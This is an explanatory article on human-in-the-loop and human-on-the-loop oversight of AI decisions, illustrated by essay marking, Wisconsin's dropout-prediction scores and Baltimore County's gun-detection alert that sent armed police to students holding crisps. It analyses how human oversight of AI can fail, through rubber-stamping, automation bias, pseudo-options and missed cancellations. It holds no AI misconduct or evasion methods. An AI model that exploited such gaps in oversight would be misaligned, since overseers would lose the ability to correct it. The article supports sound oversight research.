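# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI decisions in schools and other institutions

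## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight are two ways of keeping a person involved when an AI system helps make decisions about people. They differ in what happens if that person does nothing, as the example of marking a school essay shows.

Suppose a school uses software to mark essays, and it gives a student 14 out of 20. If the teacher is in the loop, the student does not receive the mark until she approves or changes it. If she is on the loop, the mark goes straight to the student, but she sees every mark on a list and can change any she disagrees with. If she is out of the loop, the mark goes to the student and into the record without any teacher seeing it. If the teacher is ill for a week, students receive no marks under the first arrangement but still receive them under the other two.

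A person is in the loop when no decision takes effect until they have contributed to it. A person is on the loop when the system acts by default but they can prevent, change or reverse what it does. People are out of the loop when nobody approves the decision or can correct it.

### Gates and switches

People use these terms more loosely than those definitions suggest. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that "human in the loop" can mean either a worker who labels the examples a learning system is least sure of or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. The process can run without the manager but not without the worker. They propose dropping the image of a person "in" or "on" something and asking what causes what.

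On this account, a person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, so it stops and waits for it. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person could step in to prevent, modify or override a decision, or to alter the process itself.

A teacher who clicks "approve" on thirty marks without reading an essay is still in the loop, because no marks would go out without her clicks. Her fault is rubber-stamping, which means approving routinely without making one's own judgement. A colleague who spends the evening watching marks go out, and changes none, has no causal effect on any of them, but her watching is still useful because she would have caught a bad mark if there had been one.

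The same test separates two adjacent levels on an influential scale of automation that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The scale ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, in the wording that Baum and Laux quote, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". This is one more step up the scale, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because the human's silence no longer stops the decision. At level 5 the mark of 14 waits for the teacher's approval, while at level 6 it goes out at six o'clock unless she objects. Giving her a week to object instead of an hour would not turn the veto back into an approval. If she is inattentive, marks are late at level 5 and go out unchecked at level 6.

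Switches come in several forms, and Baum and Laux sort them by when the person acts:

- **Live control.** The teacher can change a mark before it takes effect. Speed is beside the point: if the school stores up a week's marks and the head of department can alter them before they go out on Friday, that is still live control, only slow.
- **Control after the event**, or asynchronous review. Someone checks the system's past decisions in order to correct its future ones, say by going through last month's marks and adjusting the settings.
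- **Control by limits set in advance.** In January the department bars the software from giving a fail. In March it looks at the results and redraws the limit. The redrawing matters, because Baum and Laux count a limit that nobody can revisit as ordinary design.

Only live control can change a particular decision before it takes effect. A teacher who raises a mark the following week, after a complaint, is correcting a decision that has already taken effect. This delay does little harm with a homework mark, but a suspension can't be undone once the student has served it.

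Who can set a particular limit depends on who controls that part of the system. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A school is normally a deployer. It sets up, uses and inspects the software within the longer period in which the provider maintains and updates the product. A head of department may be able to stop the software from giving failing grades but unable to retrain a model that misreads dialect.

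An institution can also require human review for only some decisions. Under confidence routing, a person receives only the cases where the system's confidence in its answer is low. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a careful version, in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed beforehand. If the set contains only one answer, it is accepted without review, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, having people choose from such a set has made the combined human and machine decisions more accurate. The weakness of confidence routing is that nobody reviews the wrong answers in which the system has high confidence.

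Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which decision is meant. If a teacher signs every end-of-year grade but the essay marks behind it go out unchecked, she is in the loop for the grade and out of it for the essays. Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car. Its driver must confirm each lane change, can override the choice of route, and cannot react in time to emergency braking, though she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

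### How much the system does

Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop is separate from how much work the institution has handed over to the system. A system may recommend an action, carry it out, or carry it out and then judge whether that action was good enough. As the essay shows, any of these systems can be set up to wait for a person's approval or to run while a person can stop it.

| Degree of delegation | With a gate | With a switch |
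|---|---|---|
| Recommending | Software suggests 14; the teacher has to enter a mark | Software sends the student advice on redrafting; the teacher can withdraw or correct it |
| Executing | Software records the mark and emails the parents once the teacher approves | Software records and emails at once; the teacher can reverse the entry and write again |
| Self-evaluating | Software marks, checks its own marking, redoes it if need be, then waits for the teacher | Software releases the mark when its own check comes out well; the teacher can reopen it |

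Saying that a system only recommends is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Advice that goes directly to a student affects the student whether or not a teacher is involved, and a score that everyone later in the process relies on may determine the outcome before the official decision. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this point in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

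The person sees less of the work further down the table. A teacher who approves marks from a self-evaluating system sees only the version that passed the system's own check, and may never learn that the first attempt gave the essay a 9. The problem is worst with AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and use other software along the way, because one approval at the end can cover dozens of earlier choices.

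### The price of a gate

Schools give up approval gates mostly because reading takes time. Suppose a school has 900 students who each write one essay a week. Without software, the English teachers spend ten minutes marking each essay, or 150 hours a week in total. If software proposes the marks and teachers still read each essay before approving its mark, they need six minutes an essay, or 90 hours a week. For a department of six, that is still 15 hours each. Under that pressure, teachers start spending one minute on each essay instead of six.

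Alternatively, marks go out at once, and teachers read only the 45 essays whose marks students query, plus 45 chosen at random from the rest. At six minutes per essay, the reading takes nine hours.

Suppose 36 of the 900 marks are badly wrong. A careful reading catches nine in ten of the bad marks it covers, and a one-minute glance catches a quarter. Students query half of the bad marks, and the random sample reveals about one of the remaining 18.

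| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Teacher hours a week | Bad marks put right | Bad marks left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, six minutes an essay | 90 | 32 | 4 |
| Gate, one minute an essay | 15 | 9 | 27 |
| Switch, 90 essays read with care | 9 | 17 | 19 |

The careful gate is by far the safest but takes ten times as long as the switch. The hurried gate, which nominally gives every student a human decision, does worse than the switch and takes longer. But the switch's result depends on students complaining. If they query only one bad mark in ten, as they might when the errors are mostly generous, the switch corrects about 5 bad marks and misses 31, which is worse than the hurried gate. Doubling the number of essays also doubles the hours a gate takes, whereas the hours a switch takes rise only with the number of complaints and the size of the sample the school chooses to read.

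### Where the vocabulary came from

Engineers used the phrase "human in the loop" long before schools did. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds it in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems "containing a human in the loop". A loop here is a cycle of measuring, acting and measuring again, like a thermostat's, and the division depended only on whether a person was part of that cycle.

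Researchers on automation soon found that taking people out of the loop did not relieve them of the work. The classic statement of this is Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". In Baum and Laux's summary, automation changes the human job instead of abolishing it, and often makes the remaining work more demanding just when the person is less practised and less engaged. The skill needed to supervise the machine comes from doing the work that the machine has taken over. For example, a teacher who has let software mark essays for two years must decide whether a 14 should have been an 11, when she has marked few essays lately to compare it with. Sterz and colleagues report a related irony, that institutions often bring in a system because they expect it to judge better than humans, and then appoint the same humans to check it.

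The terms became widely known through weapons policy. In 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three classes. Weapons with a human in the loop select targets and use force only on a human command, those with a human on the loop act under an operator who can override them, and those with a human out of the loop need no human input. Speed pushed the military from approving each action to supervising automatic systems, much as the volume of decisions pushes schools. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, since 1980. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a person normally controls the gun directly, but the operator can turn on an automatic mode when more missiles arrive than a person can track.

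The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which revised a 2012 text, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. Officials sometimes mistakenly describe this as a rule that a human must be in the loop. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says that it deliberately leaves those words out. He gives the example of a future missile that finds its own target by computer vision after launch and cannot be called back. In his view, the commander who authorised the use of force and the operator who fired have exercised human judgment. In Baum and Laux's terms, there is a gate at the launch but no live switch afterwards, so the only remaining control is limits set in advance. Under the directive, a weapon that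 cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or get further input from an operator.

How much judgment is "appropriate" has never been clear. A draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would write the phrase into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and have adequate monitoring data, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). President Trump had meanwhile ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports.

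### Whether to keep the words

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop talking about loops because, he argues, nobody can say where the loop is. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one in front, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is managing speed and distance. The line is harder to draw for more general AI systems.

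He also objects that the term sets no standard for what the person contributes. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as much as someone who understands the situation. He borrows a list of nine roles that humans play in automated decisions from the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The roles range from correcting errors to being a "warm body" whose presence merely preserves a job, and a person in any of them would qualify as a human in the loop.

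Describing oversight in terms of a loop also focuses attention on whoever was at the controls. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli's last complaint is that people who use this vocabulary start with the machine and then look for a place to put the human.

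He would substitute "meaningful human control", which by his definition exists if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". Horowitz also wants to stop using the term "loop", but he reports that the US government has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing weapons receive. He prefers "human judgment", which Congress is now trying to define. Both replacements depend on an adjective, "meaningful" or "appropriate", that someone still has to define.

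DiNapoli concedes that the words are appealing, may be useful elsewhere, and can describe a single, well-defined decision cycle. Many school decisions are like that, such as a mark, a place on a course or a referral to a counsellor. The loop is easier to find once people say which decision they mean, and the description can still include designers and purchasers through the limits they set in advance. DiNapoli is right that the words set no standard, and Baum and Laux accept this. They use "in" and "on" to describe what happens if the person does nothing, and leave the quality of the person's contribution to a separate test. The words are worth keeping for that purpose, because a parent can learn from them that marks go out unless a teacher objects, which she could not learn from "meaningful control".

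### Four conditions of effective oversight

An overseer is the person whom an institution assigns to watch an AI system's work and intervene in it. Baum and Laux add that this person must be prepared for the task and able to reduce the risks substantially, and they define the role as on the loop. A teacher who approves each mark takes part in the marking, so she is badly placed to check it independently. One person can hold both roles, but then it helps if someone else, perhaps the head of department, looks for patterns in what she has approved. Baum and Laux also think that a well-prepared person who can stop the system may protect people better than a required approval given perfunctorily, which is relevant to the EU's legal duty of effective oversight.

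Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, derive four conditions for effective oversight from its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. An overseer can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, but one who falls far enough short on any of them is ineffective, however well they meet the others.

**The overseer can know what is going on.** They call this epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk coming and to know what would avert it. A teacher who sees only "14/20" cannot tell that the software skipped a page of the scan, but she can if she also has the essay and the score for each criterion. The order in which she sees them matters too. People who see the machine's number first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so one remedy is to have the teacher decide on her own mark before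 she sees the software's. That may not be enough after years of use. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose whole sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the warning system, even when she overrules it. A teacher's sense of what work deserves a 14 could change in the same way.

**The overseer must be able to change the outcome.** Merely watching is never enough. For software that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues suggest it might be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Controls that seem to do something but don't, called "pseudo-options", are not enough. A "dispute this mark" button is a pseudo-option if the school office never opens the disputes, or if the marks went into the report cards the night before. A veto that is available for only a few seconds is nearly one too.

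**The overseer can keep attention on the task.** Sterz and colleagues call this self-control, but they mean more than willpower, because a job can be so dull that no normal person could stay focused on it. A teacher checking 300 marks on a Sunday night, nearly all of them fine, is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Psychologists describe it as using the machine's output instead of actively looking for information. A reliable system makes the bias worse because it becomes sensible to attend to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit that researchers call "learned carelessness". Operators do sometimes catch a machine's errors, and practice on deliberately faulty output can make them better at it. A school could try training teachers on marks it knows to be wrong.

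**The overseer has reason to do the job well.** The paper's extreme example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly. Such a person may have the knowledge, power and concentration the job needs. Ordinary conflicts of interest are more common. A deputy head who is responsible for both fair marking and the school's results has an incentive to correct marks that are too low and leave those that are too high. Paperwork can also discourage teachers from correcting marks. If overruling the software means writing a report and agreeing with it takes one click, some teachers will agree with marks they doubt.

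How much of each condition is enough depends on the stakes, and Sterz and colleagues do not set a threshold. An overseer who knows rather little is good enough for a weekly homework mark, but not for an examination that decides a university place. The paper does conclude that knowledge, power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A teacher who never saw the essay, or whose corrections had no effect, is not responsible for the mark in that sense, even if she is on record as approving it.

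## Dropout predictions in Wisconsin: a system that only recommends

In 2012 Wisconsin began predicting which of its middle-school students would fail to finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, posted a score for each student on a website. The system was designed to keep school staff in the loop, so a student got extra help only if someone at the school read the score and arranged the help.

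The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction ran the system. Its web page explaining the scores to schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, lists the main inputs as attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test results in English and mathematics, all from the previous school year. The model also used the student's school and demographic group. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), the first large-scale evaluation of the system, reports more than 40 inputs, including race, gender and family income.

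The score ran from 0 to 100. The department explained that a score of 60 meant that 60% of earlier students with similar records had graduated on time. It sorted students into three risk categories by adding and subtracting the score's margin of error and comparing the resulting range with a cutoff of 78.5. Students were high risk if the whole range was below the cutoff, moderate risk if the range included it, and low risk if the whole range was above it. With a typical margin of 3 points, a student who scored 74 was high risk, one who scored 77 was moderate risk, and one who scored 83 was low risk. About 11% of students were rated high risk each year.

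School administrators could log on to see their own students' scores, and those in more than two-thirds of districts did so regularly. High-school counsellors were the main users and relied on the scores to sort each new group of ninth-graders. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction recommended, but did not require, that schools attend to high-risk students first. It called the score "a starting point for inquiry" and told staff to combine it with newer information of their own. Staff could also see separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results, which gave some indication of what help to try. If a high-risk student had low attendance, for example, the department suggested a research-based programme to improve it.

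### How good the predictions were

By 2021, enough students had reached graduation age to check the forecasts against what happened. Perdomo and colleagues did this for about 215,000 students scored in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and just under 70% of the high-risk students. In about 80% of pairs of one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the on-time graduate had the better score, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

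The system sorted students fairly well, but about seven in ten of those it marked as high risk graduated on time. Some may have graduated because a counsellor stepped in, but it is impossible to tell from the data which students were helped and which were never in danger.

The scores also underestimated students' chances of graduating on time, especially for White students. Among students whose real chance was 80%, White students scored around 35 and non-White students closer to 60. A counsellor who worked up the list from the lowest score would have reached the White students first, although both groups needed help equally. This error worked against one of the state's aims, which was to narrow the racial gap in graduation.

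In April 2023 the journalist Todd Feathers reported a racial gap that seems to go in the opposite direction. His article in The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, described an internal analysis by the department. In that analysis, the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for White students. A false alarm here means that DEWS predicted a student would not graduate on time, but the student did.

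Both findings can be true, because a false alarm rate can mean either the share of flagged students who graduated or the share of graduates who had been flagged. The example below uses Wisconsin's real graduation rates for 2019–20, about 94% for White students and 75% for Black students, but the other numbers are invented.

| | 1,000 White students | 1,000 Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
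| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 500 |
| Flagged, but graduate on time | 35 | 300 |
| Share of flags that prove wrong | 70% | 60% |
| Share of graduates who carried a flag | 4% | 40% |

In this example, a flag is slightly more likely to be correct when the student is Black, which fits what Perdomo and colleagues found. But a Black student who will graduate is ten times as likely as a White one to start high school flagged as a probable dropout. A gap as large as 42 points makes more sense as a difference in how often future graduates are wrongly flagged.

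Whether the label harms students depends on how people respond to it. The Markup worried that the labels would lower teachers' opinions of students, particularly students of colour, but nobody has measured how often that happened. The design is still weak here, because students got help only if a counsellor acted, while teachers could see "high risk" beside a name and expect less of the student without anyone having approved the label. The reporting soon had an effect outside Wisconsin, when the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, used it to argue that civil rights law was failing to protect students from racial discrimination (García Mathewson, 2023, *Dropout risk system under scrutiny after The Markup report*).

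### Whether a high-risk label helped

Ideally, the school steps in after a warning of this kind and the student graduates despite the prediction. To see whether this happened, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the line between moderate and high risk. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was labeled high risk, while a much similar student at 78.6 was not. If the graduation rate jumps at the line, the label is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

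The comparison covered 1,888 students within a point of the cutoff, all in districts that logged on at least once a year. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The moderate-risk label, compared with low risk, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. A gain of 5 points would be substantial, roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no gain. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, quoted a blunter version that reported no evidence of benefit.

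This method can only detect an effect of the label. Counsellors could also see the scores, and one who went by the scores and ignored the categories would have treated students at 78.4 and 78.6 alike. Perdomo and colleagues therefore ran a second test for any effect of the predictions on outcomes, and it was inconclusive too.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), drawing on The Markup's reporting, notes that the department neither gave schools prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores nor systematically collected data on what they did in response. The lack of guidelines may be one reason for the weak result. Without the data, the state could not have distinguished a counsellor who arranged tutoring for every high-risk student from one who took no action.

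Even well-organised help may not be enough to raise graduation rates. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* reports a randomised trial of a mature support programme with 2,528 students in two disadvantaged city districts, where the overall effect on graduation was small and statistically insignificant. A counsellor in Wisconsin could know who was at risk and was free to disagree with the software, but she may have lacked the power to change the outcome, one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

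Perdomo and colleagues go further and doubt that schools needed individual scores to direct their help. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% of the full model's group graduated on time, compared with 68% of the other's. Both groups needed help, so a programme that raised each student's chances of graduating by 5 percentage points would do about as much good in either. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts, and those schools can be identified without individual scores. Targeting by school would miss struggling students at thriving schools, though staff there have fewer such students to look after.

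The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the system on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the department described this as a pause to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students, and did not mention race or accuracy. Its website still had a notice in August 2026 that the data are no longer available. The state's on-time graduation rate reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. The rate is weak evidence for or against DEWS, because many of those students had started high school while it was still running.

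### Whether people decide better with a recommendation

Nobody compared the counsellors' judgement with the scores, so it is unknown whether a Wisconsin counsellor with a score did better than a counsellor or a score alone. People who argue for keeping a person in the loop usually assume that the combination does better. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, calls this "an uninterrogated assumption". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him in criticising the routine use of "human in the loop" as a reassurance.

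Experiments elsewhere have tested the assumption. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in DEWS.

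The results are in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. The researchers used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for both.

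| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's, so they sometimes reject the correct one.

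These results do not show that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, although Wilson and colleagues infer this from them. When the AI was better than the person, people gained more from its help than usual (0.74, compared with 0.64 overall), but less than they would have by accepting every answer. The average also does not mean that schools should remove the counsellor. An institution often doesn't know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better, and it may want a person to decide for legal or ethical reasons that an accuracy score does not measure.

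Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read new studies, and by October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong, but the result closely matches the one they had reached by hand from almost entirely different studies. Results tended to be better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the studies differ in too many other ways to show that dividing the work was the cause.

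In experiments on risk scores published in 2019, Green and his colleague Yiling Chen paid online workers to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or get arrested again before trial. Some workers saw only a short profile of the defendant, and others also saw an algorithm's estimate. Workers who saw the estimate still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did, and they could not judge its accuracy or their own. The estimate also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. When Green and Chen later added loan applications and tried other ways of presenting the score, people still did not rely on it more when it performed better. The workers had no experience of the courts, and they knew nothing about a defendant that the algorithm did not.

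### When people overrule a wrong score

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were in a better position. They answer calls alleging abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If any child scores 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

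Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, as though a family had no history with a particular service, so the tool had been showing some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The workers were paying attention to the tool, since their decisions had changed after it arrived. But they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when overruling it meant going to a supervisor.

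They could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. A fully automatic process would have acted on the zeros. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), in its summary of the study, stresses that the correct information was still in the record systems when it was missing from the score.

The study is limited because most of the errors were small, and a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have shown, whether or not it was wrong about the child. Still, these were real decisions by experienced staff, who did not know that anyone would later check how they handled faulty scores.

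Teachers did less well in an experiment much closer to school life. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise that had supposedly been marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

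A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark. When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average if it supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if it supposedly came from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

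Much of the error therefore had nothing to do with AI. Teachers also corrected a colleague's harsh mark too little, because people's judgments shift towards any number already on the page. Labelling the mark as AI-generated made teachers correct it somewhat less, but only for the student who deserved more. Goulas and colleagues think harsh marking made the AI seem more competent to teachers. This explanation is weak, because they asked about competence after the teachers had given their marks, and teachers on average rated the AI's ability below a colleague's. The exercise was also artificially easy and had no consequences for a real student. A teacher with a real essay and no checklist might defer to the software more, or might read more carefully.

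Access to evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers had the evidence they needed on the page, as the call workers did in their records. Familiarity with the work seems to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the nine had used online workers with no stake in the answer. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong AI suggestions about tutoring decisions misled both tutors and members of the public, but they misled tutors less in most conditions. The tutors lost that advantage when the AI gave only a written argument for its answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the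 US military academy did so in 3.9%.

Effort also affects whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to fix a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. The call workers in Allegheny County also faced extra work, since they had to persuade a supervisor, but they often overruled the tool anyway. They had a stronger reason to make the effort than people checking labels in an online task, because a child's safety was at stake.

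Experts can also underuse good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but improved when they received background information about the case that the AI did not have. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence even though the two overlapped.

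A counsellor in Wisconsin had information of this kind. The score was based on the previous year's attendance and test results, while she might know that a student's father had died in September or that another student had settled into a new school. Where she had no information beyond the model's data, the experiments give little reason to expect that she improved on its predictions. A school can test whether its counsellors add anything to the scores by having them list the students they are worried about before they see the scores, then following every student flagged by either the counsellors or the model until graduation.

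## Gun detection in Baltimore County: a cancelled alert that still brought armed police

In Wisconsin, a student got extra help only if a counsellor acted on the score. Baltimore County, Maryland, similarly planned for police to respond to its gun-detection system only after trained staff had checked the picture and confirmed a gun. On 20 October 2025, staff reviewed a picture from Kenwood High School and decided that it did not show a gun. Police still arrived seventeen minutes later and handcuffed four teenagers.

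### From the camera to the police

The software, Gun Detect, comes from the Virginia company Omnilert. The district introduced it in 2023 and by the spring of 2024 had connected it to more than 7,000 existing cameras across all its schools. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains the company's part of the process, and the *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025) explains the district's part.

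1. The software searches camera images for objects that look like firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat.
2. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image. They either discard it or forward it to the district, with an enlarged picture and a short video.
3. Safety staff in the district's central office validate or cancel the alert.
4. If they validate it, they notify the county police. If they cancel it, nobody should take any further action.

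When the district bought Omnilert's product, Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described a platform that could lock doors, send alerts and notify the police automatically. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, argued there that detecting and verifying a shooter was not enough, and that the automated response determined whether people lived or died. Baltimore County instead had district staff review alerts before the police were called. The review takes a minute or two, a delay that could be disastrous during a shooting. But if the software had called the police by itself, they would have been on their way to Kenwood before anyone in the district had looked at the picture.

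The district also sends the alerts, and any cancellations, to other administrators and staff, including school principals, "for awareness purposes". They do not validate or cancel alerts, but they see the picture at the same time as the people who do.

### The evening of 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. A school camera recorded him holding something, and the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to the lawsuit the four students later filed. Omnilert's monitoring staff thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it. The district gives these times for what followed.

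| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to the district |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two of the district's safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

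The principal had received the alert as a text message, followed its link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The cancellation came as another text message, which state investigators later found was easy to overlook while zooming in on a phone. According to The Baltimore Banner, a local news organisation, she told the investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and heard from the police that they had already cleared the grounds.

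The students' lawyers allege, in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, that in the 7:17 exchange the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the officer passed it on. A screenshot does not update when someone cancels the alert. By the time the first police officer set out, the message had also become a report of a person with a weapon, which sounds like a witness's account.

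*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the stop as the students describe it in their complaint. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. When the searches turned up nothing, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". A month later, Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where police had found him, his grandfather told The Banner.

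### What the state's investigators found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigates complaints about public schools, reported on the incident in November 2025. It had received several complaints, including some that the software targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour.

The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip, and not to the blue crisp packet itself. Omnilert had blamed the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way he held it. Both explanations involve how Allen held the packet, and in both the software had very little evidence of a gun.

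The report cleared the system of bias on the grounds, according to The Banner, that the software does not consider a person's race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. This makes deliberate targeting unlikely, but it does not show whether the errors fall equally on everyone. Even without data on race, a detector can misread a phone in a dark hand more often than one in a pale hand if its training images included too few dark hands. Testing for this would require comparing false alarms across groups, as researchers did with the scores in Wisconsin. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, separately questioned whether the principal would have called the police on white students, which no finding about the software can answer.

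The district told investigators that it had trained principals and their deputies in person to use Omnilert before switching the system on, but it produced no attendance logs. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given nobody individual training.

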